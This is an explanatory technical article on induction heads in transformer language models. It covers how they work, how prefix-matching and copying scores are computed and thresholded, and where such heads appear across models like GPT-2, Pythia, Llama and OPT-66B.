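# Induction heads in large language models: how they are detected and what they do

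## What an induction head is and why large models are harder to study

Induction heads are components of transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models, and they continue repeated text. If a passage contains "Mr Dursley" and "Mr" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to the earlier "Dursley" and makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. After any pair A B, the head makes B more likely when A appears again, even if A and B never appeared side by side in the training data.

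Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They found them in transformers with only two layers, which are small enough to analyze by hand. A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the heads appeared in every standard model they examined with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

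Ordinary text contains many patterns that an induction head could use. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, examined 41.7 billion tokens of training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. They found that 31.7% of the tokens completed a pair that had occurred earlier in the same context, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. An induction head will not predict all of these correctly, because a token such as "Mr" may have had several different continuations by then.

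In the two-layer models, researchers can explain the behaviour step by step from the weights. It is much harder to establish whether the same explanation holds in a model with dozens of layers, because of how a transformer works.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model has a fixed vocabulary, typically some tens of thousands of tokens. Common words usually have their own token, and rarer ones are split into several, sometimes oddly. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention that " Ralph" with a leading space can be one token, while "Ralph" without it becomes "R" and "alph". At each position, the model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually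 came next.

Each position in the model carries a long vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still widely used in research, the vector has 768 entries. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Different components can write in different directions of the same vector, so one position can hold several pieces of information at once without much interference, which the induction mechanism requires.

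Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information from earlier positions to later ones. It consists of attention heads that run in parallel, each adding its output to the stream. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original size. Each layer is preceded by a layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset.

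An attention head does two things that Elhage and colleagues showed to be separable. Write $x_i$ for the stream at the position where the head is working and $x_j$ for the stream at some earlier position. The head first computes a score

$x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$

for each $j$, by forming a "query" $W_Q x_i$ and a "key" $W_K x_j$ and taking their dot product. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds

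$\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$

to the stream at position $i$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_O$ and $W_V$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. One can record a head's attention weights, run the model again with those weights held fixed, and what is left of the head is a plain linear map. That makes it possible to study the two circuits one at a time.

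### The two-head mechanism

An attention head cannot perform induction alone. In a one-layer model, the attention score from the second "Mr" to "Dursley" can depend only on those two tokens and their positions. Induction needs the score to depend on the token *before* "Dursley", and there is no earlier layer to copy that information to the position of "Dursley".

One-layer models therefore learn a cruder form of copying. Elhage and colleagues found that heads in these models attend from the current token to any earlier token that could plausibly come next, and copy it. By the researchers' measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Such a head might well raise the probability of "Dursley" after "Mr", but only because surnames tend to follow "Mr" in the training data. It would do the same if "Dursley" had appeared earlier in a different sentence, away from "Mr".

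With a second layer, the model can use the context itself. Consider the text "Mr Dursley ... Mr", treating "Dursley" as one token for simplicity. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Dursley" it attends to "Mr", and its OV circuit writes the identity of "Mr" into the residual stream there, in directions that the embedding of "Dursley" hardly uses. The residual stream at that position then encodes both the current token, "Dursley", and the previous one, "Mr".

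In the second layer, the induction head at the later "Mr" forms its query from the current token. Its keys, however, come from the directions where the previous-token head wrote. If $W_{OV}^{prev}$ is the OV circuit of the previous-token head, and $W_{QK}$ is short for $W_Q^T W_K$ in the induction head, then the score between the later "Mr" and "Dursley" contains the term

$x_{Mr}^T \, W_{QK} \, W_{OV}^{prev} \, x_{Mr}$

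with "Mr" on both sides. A product $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{prev}$ that gives high values when the two tokens are the same will send the head's attention to "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues call this use of an earlier head's output in the keys K-composition. The induction head's own OV circuit then takes the other piece of information at that position, "this is Dursley", and writes it to the current position in a form that raises the logit for "Dursley". Where no earlier match exists, the head mostly attends to the first token of the context and adds very little.

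The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's individual predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* during training. While induction heads were forming, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

Elhage and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer toy model. They ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current one. They also examined the eigenvalues of the matrices, computed from the weights, that map tokens to tokens. If these are mostly positive, tokens tend to raise their own scores, which is needed for copying in the OV circuit and for matching in the QK term above. A random matrix has about as many negative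 eigenvalues as positive ones. All the induction heads were at the positive extreme for both the OV circuit and the QK term. The researchers had selected these heads for the strength of their K-composition, which does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so the test is less circular than it may look.

Adam Scherlis of the research group Redwood Research tested the account more quantitatively in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Scherlis replaced each head's attention weights with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, 99% remained. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches and to the first token preserved about 65%, and including matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. Roughly a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore lay outside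 the simple rule. After publication, Elhage and colleagues also found a software bug in their composition measurements, and the corrected figures show that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### From weights to behaviour

This kind of analysis works because the models are simplified. They have no MLP layers, and Elhage and colleagues set layer normalisation and bias terms aside. The residual stream is then strictly a sum of embeddings and head outputs, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) spells out for a similar model. This makes it possible to multiply the matrices together all the way from input token to output logit. In a one-layer model, each head becomes two large tables, one with an attention score for every pair of tokens and one with the effect of every attended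 token on every logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so the tables are hard to read, but every step of the algorithm is visible.

Depth is one reason large models are harder to study. A head can move information that an earlier head has already moved, and each such chain acts as a "virtual" head with its own attention pattern. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 possible chains of two. The 13-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues studied has 40 layers of 40 heads, which makes about 1.2 million chains of two and over 600 million chains of three. Elhage and colleagues ignored chains of two in their small model after checking that they contributed little, but suspected that chains would matter more in larger models.

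MLP layers are a worse problem. Because they are nonlinear, one cannot multiply through them, so the expansion into token-to-token tables stops at the first MLP layer. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and attention-only methods can explain less than the remaining third because many attention heads take MLP outputs as input. An induction head deep in a large model may be matching on the output of an MLP layer, which the token-to-token tables do not cover.

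Layer normalisation is harder to deal with. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows how to absorb it into the next layer's weights by treating the standard deviation as a constant, although it changes with every input. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from every GPT-2 model. The loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03.

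Weight reading has not stood still since 2021. Elhage and colleagues measured composition between two heads by the size of the product of their matrices relative to the sizes of the matrices themselves:

$\|W_{QK} W_{OV}\|_F \, / \, (\|W_{QK}\|_F \, \|W_{OV}\|_F)$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended this score to every pair of components that could interact, MLP neurons included, in seven models. The largest, Pythia-6.9B, has about 130 billion such pairs, and the whole map took 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The strongest head-to-head scores picked out the known induction circuits, although Wang had chosen no behaviour in advance. That is impressive, but a high score means only that one component *could* read what another writes. It does not tell us what passes between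 them on a given text, and Wang still relied on interventions in the running model to check the result.

None of this was available to Olsson and colleagues in 2022, who admitted that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. They chose instead to define the heads by what they do. Under their definition, an induction head is any attention head that shows two properties on a sequence of random tokens that repeats:

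- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The random tokens are meant to rule out the cruder copying heads found in one-layer models. In English text, a head that attends from "Mr" to any earlier surname can look like an induction head. No continuation is more plausible than another in random tokens, so a head can find the right position only by using the repetition.

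A behavioural definition applies to a model of any size and is fairly simple to turn into scores. In small attention-only models, where heads can also be measured from the weights, Olsson and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure agreed well. But the definition does not specify the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A head could pass the test without relying on a previous-token head, and Olsson and colleagues had already seen signs in GPT-2 of a different mechanism that uses position information. Finding induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model therefore does not, on its own, show that the model uses the two-layer mechanism. The test also does not show what else a head does on ordinary text.

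### Two meanings of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues wanted the definition to support a larger claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is the improvement a model gains from the text it is given, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways that sound alike but can give very different results.

Most people take in-context learning to mean few-shot accuracy, largely because of the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues that introduced GPT-3. To measure it, researchers give the model a few worked examples of a task followed by a new case, and count how often it answers correctly. Şahin and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ends with Egypt. The answer, "Cairo", appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model cannot produce it by copying alone.

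Olsson and colleagues instead subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a context from the loss at the 500th, averaged the difference over many texts, and called the result the in-context learning score. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, subtract in the opposite order, so that higher means better, and call it the token-loss difference. The measure was appealing because it requires no choice of tasks, but Olsson and colleagues conceded that it also fails to isolate any particular ability.

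The token-loss difference also barely reflects whatever makes large models better at learning a task from examples. Once a model has formed induction heads, the difference is roughly 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and it is about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. A difference of this size means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times the probability late in the context that it gives early on. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction removes it.

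Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads in 12 models and measured the effect on both token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy. Induction heads mattered mainly for token-loss difference. Few-shot accuracy depended far more on function-vector heads, which output a compact representation of the task shown in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure explains much of the apparent conflict between their results and earlier ones. Şahin and colleagues suggest that token-loss difference favours induction heads because many tokens in ordinary text complete a repeated pair, so gains from copying dominate the average. They propose computing it only at positions where copying an earlier continuation would not give the right answer.

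## Scoring heads on repeated random tokens

To search a model for induction heads, researchers run it on synthetic text, score every head on both parts of the definition, and keep the heads that score high. The search takes little compute because a model computes its attention weights whenever it processes text. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, an introduction to the popular interpretability library TransformerLens, scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on ten short sequences with a few lines of code.

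### The prefix-matching score

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. The usual procedure is:

1. Draw $N$ tokens at random.
2. Write the same $N$ tokens again straight after them, so that the sequence has $2N$ positions.
3. Run the model and record every head's attention weights.
4. For each head, take the attention from each position $i$ in the second copy to position $i-N+1$, and average.

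With $A_{ij}$ for the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the score is

$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} A_{i,\,i-N+1}$

Position $i$ holds the same token as position $i-N$, so $i-N+1$ is the position right after the earlier copy. For example, with $N=4$, the sequence might be "lamp river seven cloth lamp river seven cloth". "Lamp" appears at positions 1 and 5, so an induction head at position 5 should attend to "river" at position 2. Similarly, position 6 should attend to position 3, and position 7 to position 4. If a head puts weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on those three targets, its average weight is 0.8.

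Position 8 is slightly odd because its target lies in the second copy. The token that followed the first "cloth" is the second "lamp", at position 5. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) includes this position. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) stops one position earlier and divides by $N-1$. With 50 tokens or more, the difference is negligible.

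A head that spreads its attention evenly still scores slightly above zero. Position $i$ can attend to $i$ positions, including itself, so uniform attention puts $1/i$ on the target. Averaged over the second copy, this is roughly $\ln 2 / N$, or about 0.014 for $N=50$. The chance level is much higher for very short sequences. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models with contexts of only a few tokens and simulated random attention to find how high a head could score by chance. At the 1% significance level, a head had to exceed 0.72 with a context of four tokens, 0.35 with eight and 0.16 with 16. Some of these models had scores that would look high in other settings, but Aoyama and colleagues concluded that induction heads did not form at any of the three context sizes.

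The formula is easy to get wrong by one position. Attention to $i-N$ would pick out heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current token, and attention to $i-N-1$ would pick out heads that attend to the token before that copy. Olsson and colleagues originally described the right position, but a correction they published in September 2022 reversed the wording. Their definition now literally refers to the token *before* the earlier copy, although the next sentence makes the intention clear. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an online post, gives the earlier copy itself. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues scored the 4,608 heads of the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B. Their pseudo-code uses the right position. It finds each earlier copy of the current token and reads off the attention to the next position.

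### Which tokens, and how many

Random tokens rule out the cruder copying heads of one-layer models, and they also prevent the model from relying on memorized text. A model that has seen *Harry Potter* many times in training can continue a passage from it without looking back at all. Bansal and colleagues sample tokens at random to remove such effects. In a random sequence, the model has almost no basis for predicting the next token until the repetition starts. When TransformerLens plots GPT-2 small's loss at each position, the loss is very high throughout the first copy and very low from the halfway point on.

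That plot is a useful check before scoring any heads, since a model that does not continue the sequence may have no induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues quantify this check as the share of positions in the second copy where the model's top prediction is correct. During training, this accuracy rises a little later than the scores of individual heads. It does not reflect partial progress, since a prediction still counts as wrong when the correct token has climbed from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second.

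The tokens should not be sampled uniformly from the whole vocabulary, because it contains many odd fragments that a model has rarely seen. According to the documentation of Penzai, another library for inspecting models, Google's Gemma tends to get confused by token numbers drawn uniformly at random. Olsson and colleagues excluded the most and least common tokens. Bansal and colleagues did the same, cutting 4% of the vocabulary at each end, and never used a token twice within a block. TransformerLens draws from token numbers 1,000 to 9,999 and allows duplicates, so about one in eight of its 50-token blocks contains an accidental repeat. The repeat gives a head two places to attend to, but only at one or two positions.

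The protocols differ more in the length of the block and the number of copies:

| Source | Tokens in block | Copies | Sequences | Score for uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | 10 | about 0.03 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 25 to 223 | 4 | 100 | 0.004 to 0.03 |
| TransformerLens | 50 | 2 | 10 | 0.014 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.014 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.0007 |

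When the random sequence appears four times, a token in the last copy has three earlier occurrences, and a head may divide its attention between the tokens that followed them. Bansal and colleagues add up the attention to all three, so a head that splits it evenly can still score 1. The chance levels in the table assume this sum. Olsson and colleagues describe an average over all these attention entries, which, taken literally, would give the same head a lower score because there is more than one correct position.

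Bajaj and colleagues report surprisingly high scores on blocks of 1,000 tokens, which should be a harder test because the head has to find one position among as many as 2,000. Averaged over *all* heads, the base models range from 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for Mistral-7B, and most heads within a model score about the same. These scores would mean that the typical head in Mistral places about half its attention on the single correct token, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Bansal and colleagues found high prefix-matching scores in only a small subset of OPT-66B's heads, and Yin and Steinhardt describe a long tail of low scorers across 12 models. An extra normalisation step could produce numbers like these, but Bajaj and colleagues describe none beyond the usual softmax. Their ranking of heads may still be informative, and it deserves more trust than the scores themselves,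 because removing the top-ranked heads generally damaged the recall of lists more than removing random ones.

### The copying score

A high prefix-matching score shows where a head attends, but not what it writes there. To measure the second part of the definition, researchers use direct logit attribution. At the end of a transformer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into logits. Because the stream is a sum, one can multiply a single head's output by $W_U$ and read off how much that head adds to each logit, up to the rescaling in the final layer normalisation. The part that comes from attending to position $j$ is

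$A_{ij}\, W_U W_O W_V x_j$

which is a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Olsson and colleagues subtract the mean of the entries, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The calculation follows only the direct path from the head to the logits and skips everything that later layers do with the head's output.

The copying score reduces this vector to one number per head. In Olsson and colleagues' version, the steps are:

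1. Run the model on 25 random tokens, this time without repeating them.
2. Convert the head's output at each position into logits along the direct path.
3. Subtract the mean, and set all negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU).
4. Divide the increase for the attended token by the increase for all tokens in the sequence.
5. Rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, and average over ten sequences.

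Suppose a head attends to "river" and adds 3 to the logit of "river", 1 to "lamp", and −1 to both "seven" and "cloth". Subtracting the mean of 0.5 leaves only "river" (2.5) and "lamp" (0.5) above zero, so the share for "river" is 2.5 out of 3, or about 0.83.

Olsson and colleagues say that the ratio in step 4 runs from 0 to 0.5 before rescaling, which is hard to reconcile with this description because a share of a total runs from 0 to 1. A maximum of 0.5 would make sense if the denominator counted the attended token twice, once on its own and once as part of the total. Bansal and colleagues give clearer pseudo-code, which computes an ordinary share from 0 to 1 and does not rescale it.

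Their version also differs in taking the "attended token" to be the one with the highest attention weight, and in comparing it only with tokens the head could have attended to at that point. Before subtracting the mean, it applies a softmax to the logits, which exaggerates differences. In the example above, "river" would then be the only token still above the mean, and the share would rise from 0.83 to 1. The same copying score therefore means different things in the two papers.

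### Where to draw the line

Neither score has a natural cut-off, so anyone listing induction heads has to choose a threshold. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum in which a clear subset of heads scores far above chance. The distribution was less sharp in their large models than in their small ones.

Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score to separate meaningful heads from the long tail, a cutoff they adopted from earlier work on function-vector heads. A percentage is convenient in experiments that remove heads, because it selects a comparable share of every model. But it cannot be used to count induction heads, because it fixes the number in advance at one of 48 heads in Pythia-70M and 24 of 1,200 in GPT-2 XL.

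The choice of percentage also affects which heads count as induction heads. In most of Yin and Steinhardt's models, the top function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile of prefix-matching scores. With a cut-off of 2%, the induction heads and function-vector heads do not overlap in seven of the 12 models and overlap by only 5 to 15% in the others. A cut-off of 10% would also count many function-vector heads as induction heads.

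The alternative is a fixed threshold, such as the 0.3 that a COAI Research tutorial uses on a block of 50 random tokens repeated twice. A fixed threshold allows the number of induction heads to differ between models, but one chosen for one protocol works badly for another. Applying 0.3 to the scores of Bajaj and colleagues would probably class most heads in the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma as induction heads.

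### Attention that rests on the first token

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must attend to some token even when nothing in the context matches. The online write-up *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that induction heads often attend to the first token in that case.

Many models begin every text with a special start token, which heads attend to by default. Without it, an ordinary random token takes the first position, and the heads may behave differently than they do on real text. Olsson and colleagues added a start token when they measured prefix matching but forgot it when they measured copying. They warn that without it, some heads that match prefixes on real data get anomalously low scores. The TransformerLens notebook also omits the start token. That may do little harm in GPT-2 small, but anyone adapting the code for a model that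 was always trained with a start token should add one.

Resting attention can distort the score even when the start token is present. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the start token and 0.4 on the correct target scores only 0.4 at that position. But if its OV circuit writes almost nothing when it attends to the start token, nearly all of the head's output comes from the correct target.

Value-weighted attention corrects for this. It multiplies each attention weight by the size of what the head would write from that position, and then normalises:

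$\frac{A_{ij}\,\|W_O W_V x_j\|}{\sum_k A_{ik}\,\|W_O W_V x_k\|}$

If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the start token and 0.4 on the target, and the vectors written from them have lengths 0.1 and 2, then multiplying attention by length gives 0.06 and 0.8. This weighting raises the target's share from 0.4 to 0.93.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product of attention and output size, without the normalisation, to choose which pairs of tokens to examine in heads of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper does not use it to score induction heads, but the product can replace plain attention in the prefix-matching formula with no other change. Value-weighted attention cannot replace the copying test, because it leaves out the direction of the output. A head could write a very large vector from the correct position without raising the logit of the token there.

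The detector in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.head_detector` module compares a head's whole attention pattern with an ideal induction pattern. It can exclude attention to the first token and the current token from the comparison. Without that option, even a good induction head would score lower, because the ideal pattern is empty throughout the first copy but the head must still attend to some token.

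### Heads that match without copying, and copy without matching

In practice, induction heads are identified mainly by their prefix-matching scores, because a high copying score alone is weak evidence of induction. Bansal and colleagues found far more heads in OPT-66B with high copying scores than with high prefix-matching scores. They also ranked the heads by importance for 14 language tasks and removed the least important ones first. The total prefix-matching score of the remaining heads fell little until they had removed 20% of the heads, and fell steeply only after 40%. The total copying score dropped quickly from the start, which means that even unimportant heads copy to some degree.

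The design of the copying test may be part of the problem. The test sequence does not repeat, so an induction head has nothing to match and will often attend to the first token. The test then largely measures what the OV circuit does with that token. Since the definition of an induction head concerns repeated sequences, it makes more sense to use those sequences and measure the head's direct logit attribution to the token that should come next. Aoyama and colleagues do this, dividing the head's contribution to the correct token by its contribution to the other tokens in the sample.

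Some heads attend to the correct token without raising its logit. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores too, especially if their prefix-matching scores were among the highest, but the relationship was not perfect. A head may also lower the logit of the token it attends to. The copying score hardly distinguishes such a head from one with no effect on the token, because the ReLU sets all decreases to zero. Finding suppression requires the signed values from direct logit attribution.

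### Effects that pass through later layers

Direct logit attribution is most reliable near the end of a model, where few layers remain to change the result. An induction head in the first half of a 40-layer model may have little direct effect on the correct token's logit, but later heads and MLP layers may turn its output into the right prediction. Its copying score will then be low even though it contributed to the prediction. Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses these indirect contributions. They found a high correlation between prefix matching and logit attribution, but their main model has only two layers, so little computation could occur between an induction head and the output. I don't expect the correlation to hold as well in a deep model.

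*Universal Response* (2024) applies a weak perturbation to the residual stream at a single token in a repeated random sequence and measures where the model responds. In large language models, the response is strong in the next copy at the tokens that precede the perturbed one. This is the response expected from induction, because an induction head attends to a token's earlier occurrence from the position just before the token is due to return. The measurement can include effects that pass through later layers, but it does not identify the heads responsible, so it can complement the head scores but not replace them.

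### Random tokens and ordinary text

Random tokens are unlike the text a model is trained on, so a head could behave differently on normal text. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam tested some heads on a long *Harry Potter* prompt that repeats its first paragraph. In one head of GPT-2 XL and one of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, virtually every token in the repetition attended to the token after its earlier copy. This suggests that those two heads also act as induction heads on real prose, though a paragraph repeated word for word is still rather artificial.

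Luger and colleagues score heads on a standard dataset instead. Wherever an earlier pair of tokens recurs, they measure a head's attention from the current token to the token that followed it earlier, then average these values. This shows how a head behaves on the kind of text it normally processes, but cruder copying heads can also score well, which is the problem random tokens were meant to solve.

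Both versions count only exact matches. Luger and colleagues found heads in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 that perform fuzzier kinds of induction, which the score does not measure. One head matches line endings by sound, so at "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream". To find heads that copy meaning, researchers use causal scores, which measure how intervening on a head changes the prediction.

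Scores on repeated blocks also don't show how many preceding tokens a head needs to match. Olsson and colleagues often observed induction heads that match on several. When a whole block repeats, the preceding tokens match as well, except at the start of the second copy. A head that needs two matching tokens in a row would miss only one position out of 50, so it would get almost the same score as a head that needs one.

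### Scores from the weights alone

In small attention-only models, the eigenvalue test for copying needs no text. Olsson and colleagues score a head by dividing the sum of its OV eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all are positive and −1 if all are negative. Their eigenvalue test for prefix matching does need text, because it weights each earlier head by how strongly that head attends to the previous token in an example.

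The OV test is less reliable in deeper layers because it assumes the head's input is a plain token embedding. A head in the middle of a large model might copy very well and still have eigenvalues that don't indicate copying.

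## How many induction heads there are and in which layers

Only a few percent of the heads in a large model score high on prefix matching. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) gives one of the few counts based on a fixed threshold. Crosbie and Shutova scored Llama-3-8B on 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3% of its 1,024 heads, or roughly 30, had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and some scored as high as 0.98.

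Most researchers choose the number of induction heads in advance. Yin and Steinhardt use the top 2%, which is about 20 heads in any model with 1,024. That is eight of the 384 heads in Pythia-410M, but only three in the larger Pythia-1B, which has 128 wider heads. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, take the top 50 heads of SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B with further training on speech. Crosbie and Shutova remove either the top 1% or the top 3% in their experiments. Researchers studying models with 1,024 heads have therefore worked with 10, 20, 31 or 50 induction heads. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) also defines induction heads as the top $k$ by prefix matching.

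Which heads rank highest also depends on the input. Pouw and colleagues ranked SpiritLM's heads separately on the speech tokens and the text tokens in their prompts. Only 25 heads made the top 50 on both, so the two lists together contain 75 heads. On random text tokens, the original Llama-2-7B generally scored higher than SpiritLM, so the speech training may have weakened some of the heads. Pouw and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

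A stricter definition can lower scores considerably. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) multiplies each head's prefix-matching score by its copying score, and the top head in Google's Gemma scores only 0.44. A head with 0.8 for matching and 0.55 for copying, for example, would score 0.44. The test also draws its 50 tokens from digits, operators and common mathematical tokens. Because this vocabulary is small, many tokens probably recur within a block, which gives a head several places to attend to and lowers its score further. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore much harder to reach here than in Crosbie and Shutova's test.

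### How the scores change with size

Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high induction scores stand out less clearly in large models than in small ones. Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the highest score rose slightly with size but the average score of the top 2% of heads fell, which may explain the difference.

The average score of the top 2% of heads can be lower in a larger model even if no head is weaker, because the top 2% can include more heads than there are strong ones. Suppose that a small model and a large one each have ten heads that score 0.9, and that the next ten score 0.4. If the small model has 144 heads, its top 2% is three heads, which average 0.9. If the large model has 1,024 heads, its top 2% is 20 heads, which average 0.65.

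Larger models seem to have more strong induction heads. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, measured induction attention in three Pythia models and found more high-scoring heads in the larger ones. A single head in layer 8 dominated in Pythia-160M, but no layer clearly dominated in the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models.

The count is hard to extend to the largest models. Bansal and colleagues say only that a small subset of heads in OPT-66B score highly. For each large model, Olsson and colleagues' plots highlight a sample of 100 heads chosen with a bias towards high scores, so strong heads look more common than they are.

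### Positions model by model

Layer positions are easier to compare across papers than head counts, though some papers report them only by describing a plot in words. The table below lists the positions as published. Some papers number layers from zero and others from one, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

| Model | Layers | Total heads | Where high scorers sit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
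| Anthropic, small attention-only | 2 to 6 | 24 to 72 | last layer | Olsson and colleagues |
| Anthropic, small with MLPs | 5 and 6 | 60 and 72 | mostly second-to-last layer | Olsson and colleagues |
| Anthropic, 13M to 810M | 4, 6, 10 and 16 | 32, 72, 200 and 512 | earlier than in the small models | Olsson and colleagues |
| Anthropic, 2.7B | 24 | 1,152 | most before halfway | Olsson and colleagues |
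| Anthropic, 13B | 40 | 1,600 | most before halfway | Olsson and colleagues |
| GPT-2, 117M to 1.6B | 12 to 48 | 144 to 1,200 | early-middle layers | Yin and Steinhardt |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7B | 32 | 640 | mostly from mid-depth on | Lieberum, in Olsson and colleagues |
| Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | 6 to 32 | 48 to 1,024 | early-middle layers | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 1,024 | early-middle layers | Yin and Steinhardt |
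| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 1,024 | various layers | Crosbie and Shutova |
| InternLM2-20B | 48 | 2,304 | various layers | Crosbie and Shutova |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 336 | layers 14 to 20 | Venkatesh |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 784 | middle layers | Venkatesh |
| OPT-66B | 64 | 4,608 | layer 31 and above | Bansal and colleagues |

Induction heads that use the standard mechanism can't be in the first layer, because they need information that a head in an earlier layer has written. A head that only finds the earlier copy of the current token doesn't need that information, so it can be in the first layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the strongest head of this kind in GPT-2 small is in the first layer and puts 72% of its attention on the earlier copy.

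In Anthropic's deeper models, induction heads are in relatively earlier layers. They form in the last layer of the attention-only models, while most of those in the 40-layer model are in the first 20 layers.

### Why the reports on depth disagree

Olsson and colleagues, and Yin and Steinhardt, found most induction heads in the first half of the layers or around the early middle. The exception looks like OPT-66B, where Bansal and colleagues found high prefix-matching scores from layer 31 on, which they call the upper layers.

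Part of the disagreement is about wording. Layer 31 of 64 is just before the midpoint, so the OPT-66B heads start in the middle of the model. Tom Lieberum similarly found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly from the middle layers onward. The two he names are in layer 21 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 12 of 32 in GPT-Neo, both before the midpoint.

But the models differ in how early these heads appear. Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model has a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 in layer 7 of 40, less than a fifth of the way through the model, whereas Bansal and colleagues report no comparable group in the first 30 layers of OPT-66B. Another head in the Anthropic model scores 0.94, but Olsson and colleagues place it in layer 8 in a table and in layer 26 in the text.

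The scoring method probably isn't the main cause. Crosbie and Shutova followed Bansal and colleagues' procedure on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and found high scores in various layers, so the procedure does not automatically favour late heads. Using random tokens also doesn't seem to matter much, since Pouw and colleagues found similar distributions of scores in SpiritLM on random sequences and on ordinary prompts.

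The difference in block length could still matter. Crosbie and Shutova always repeated a block of 50 tokens, while Bansal and colleagues averaged over 100 blocks of 25 to 223 tokens, only 38 of which are shorter than 100 tokens. If an early head in OPT-66B matched perfectly over short distances but failed beyond about 100 tokens, its average score would be below 0.4, and it might not stand out on a map of the whole model. Scoring the short and long blocks separately would show whether such heads exist.

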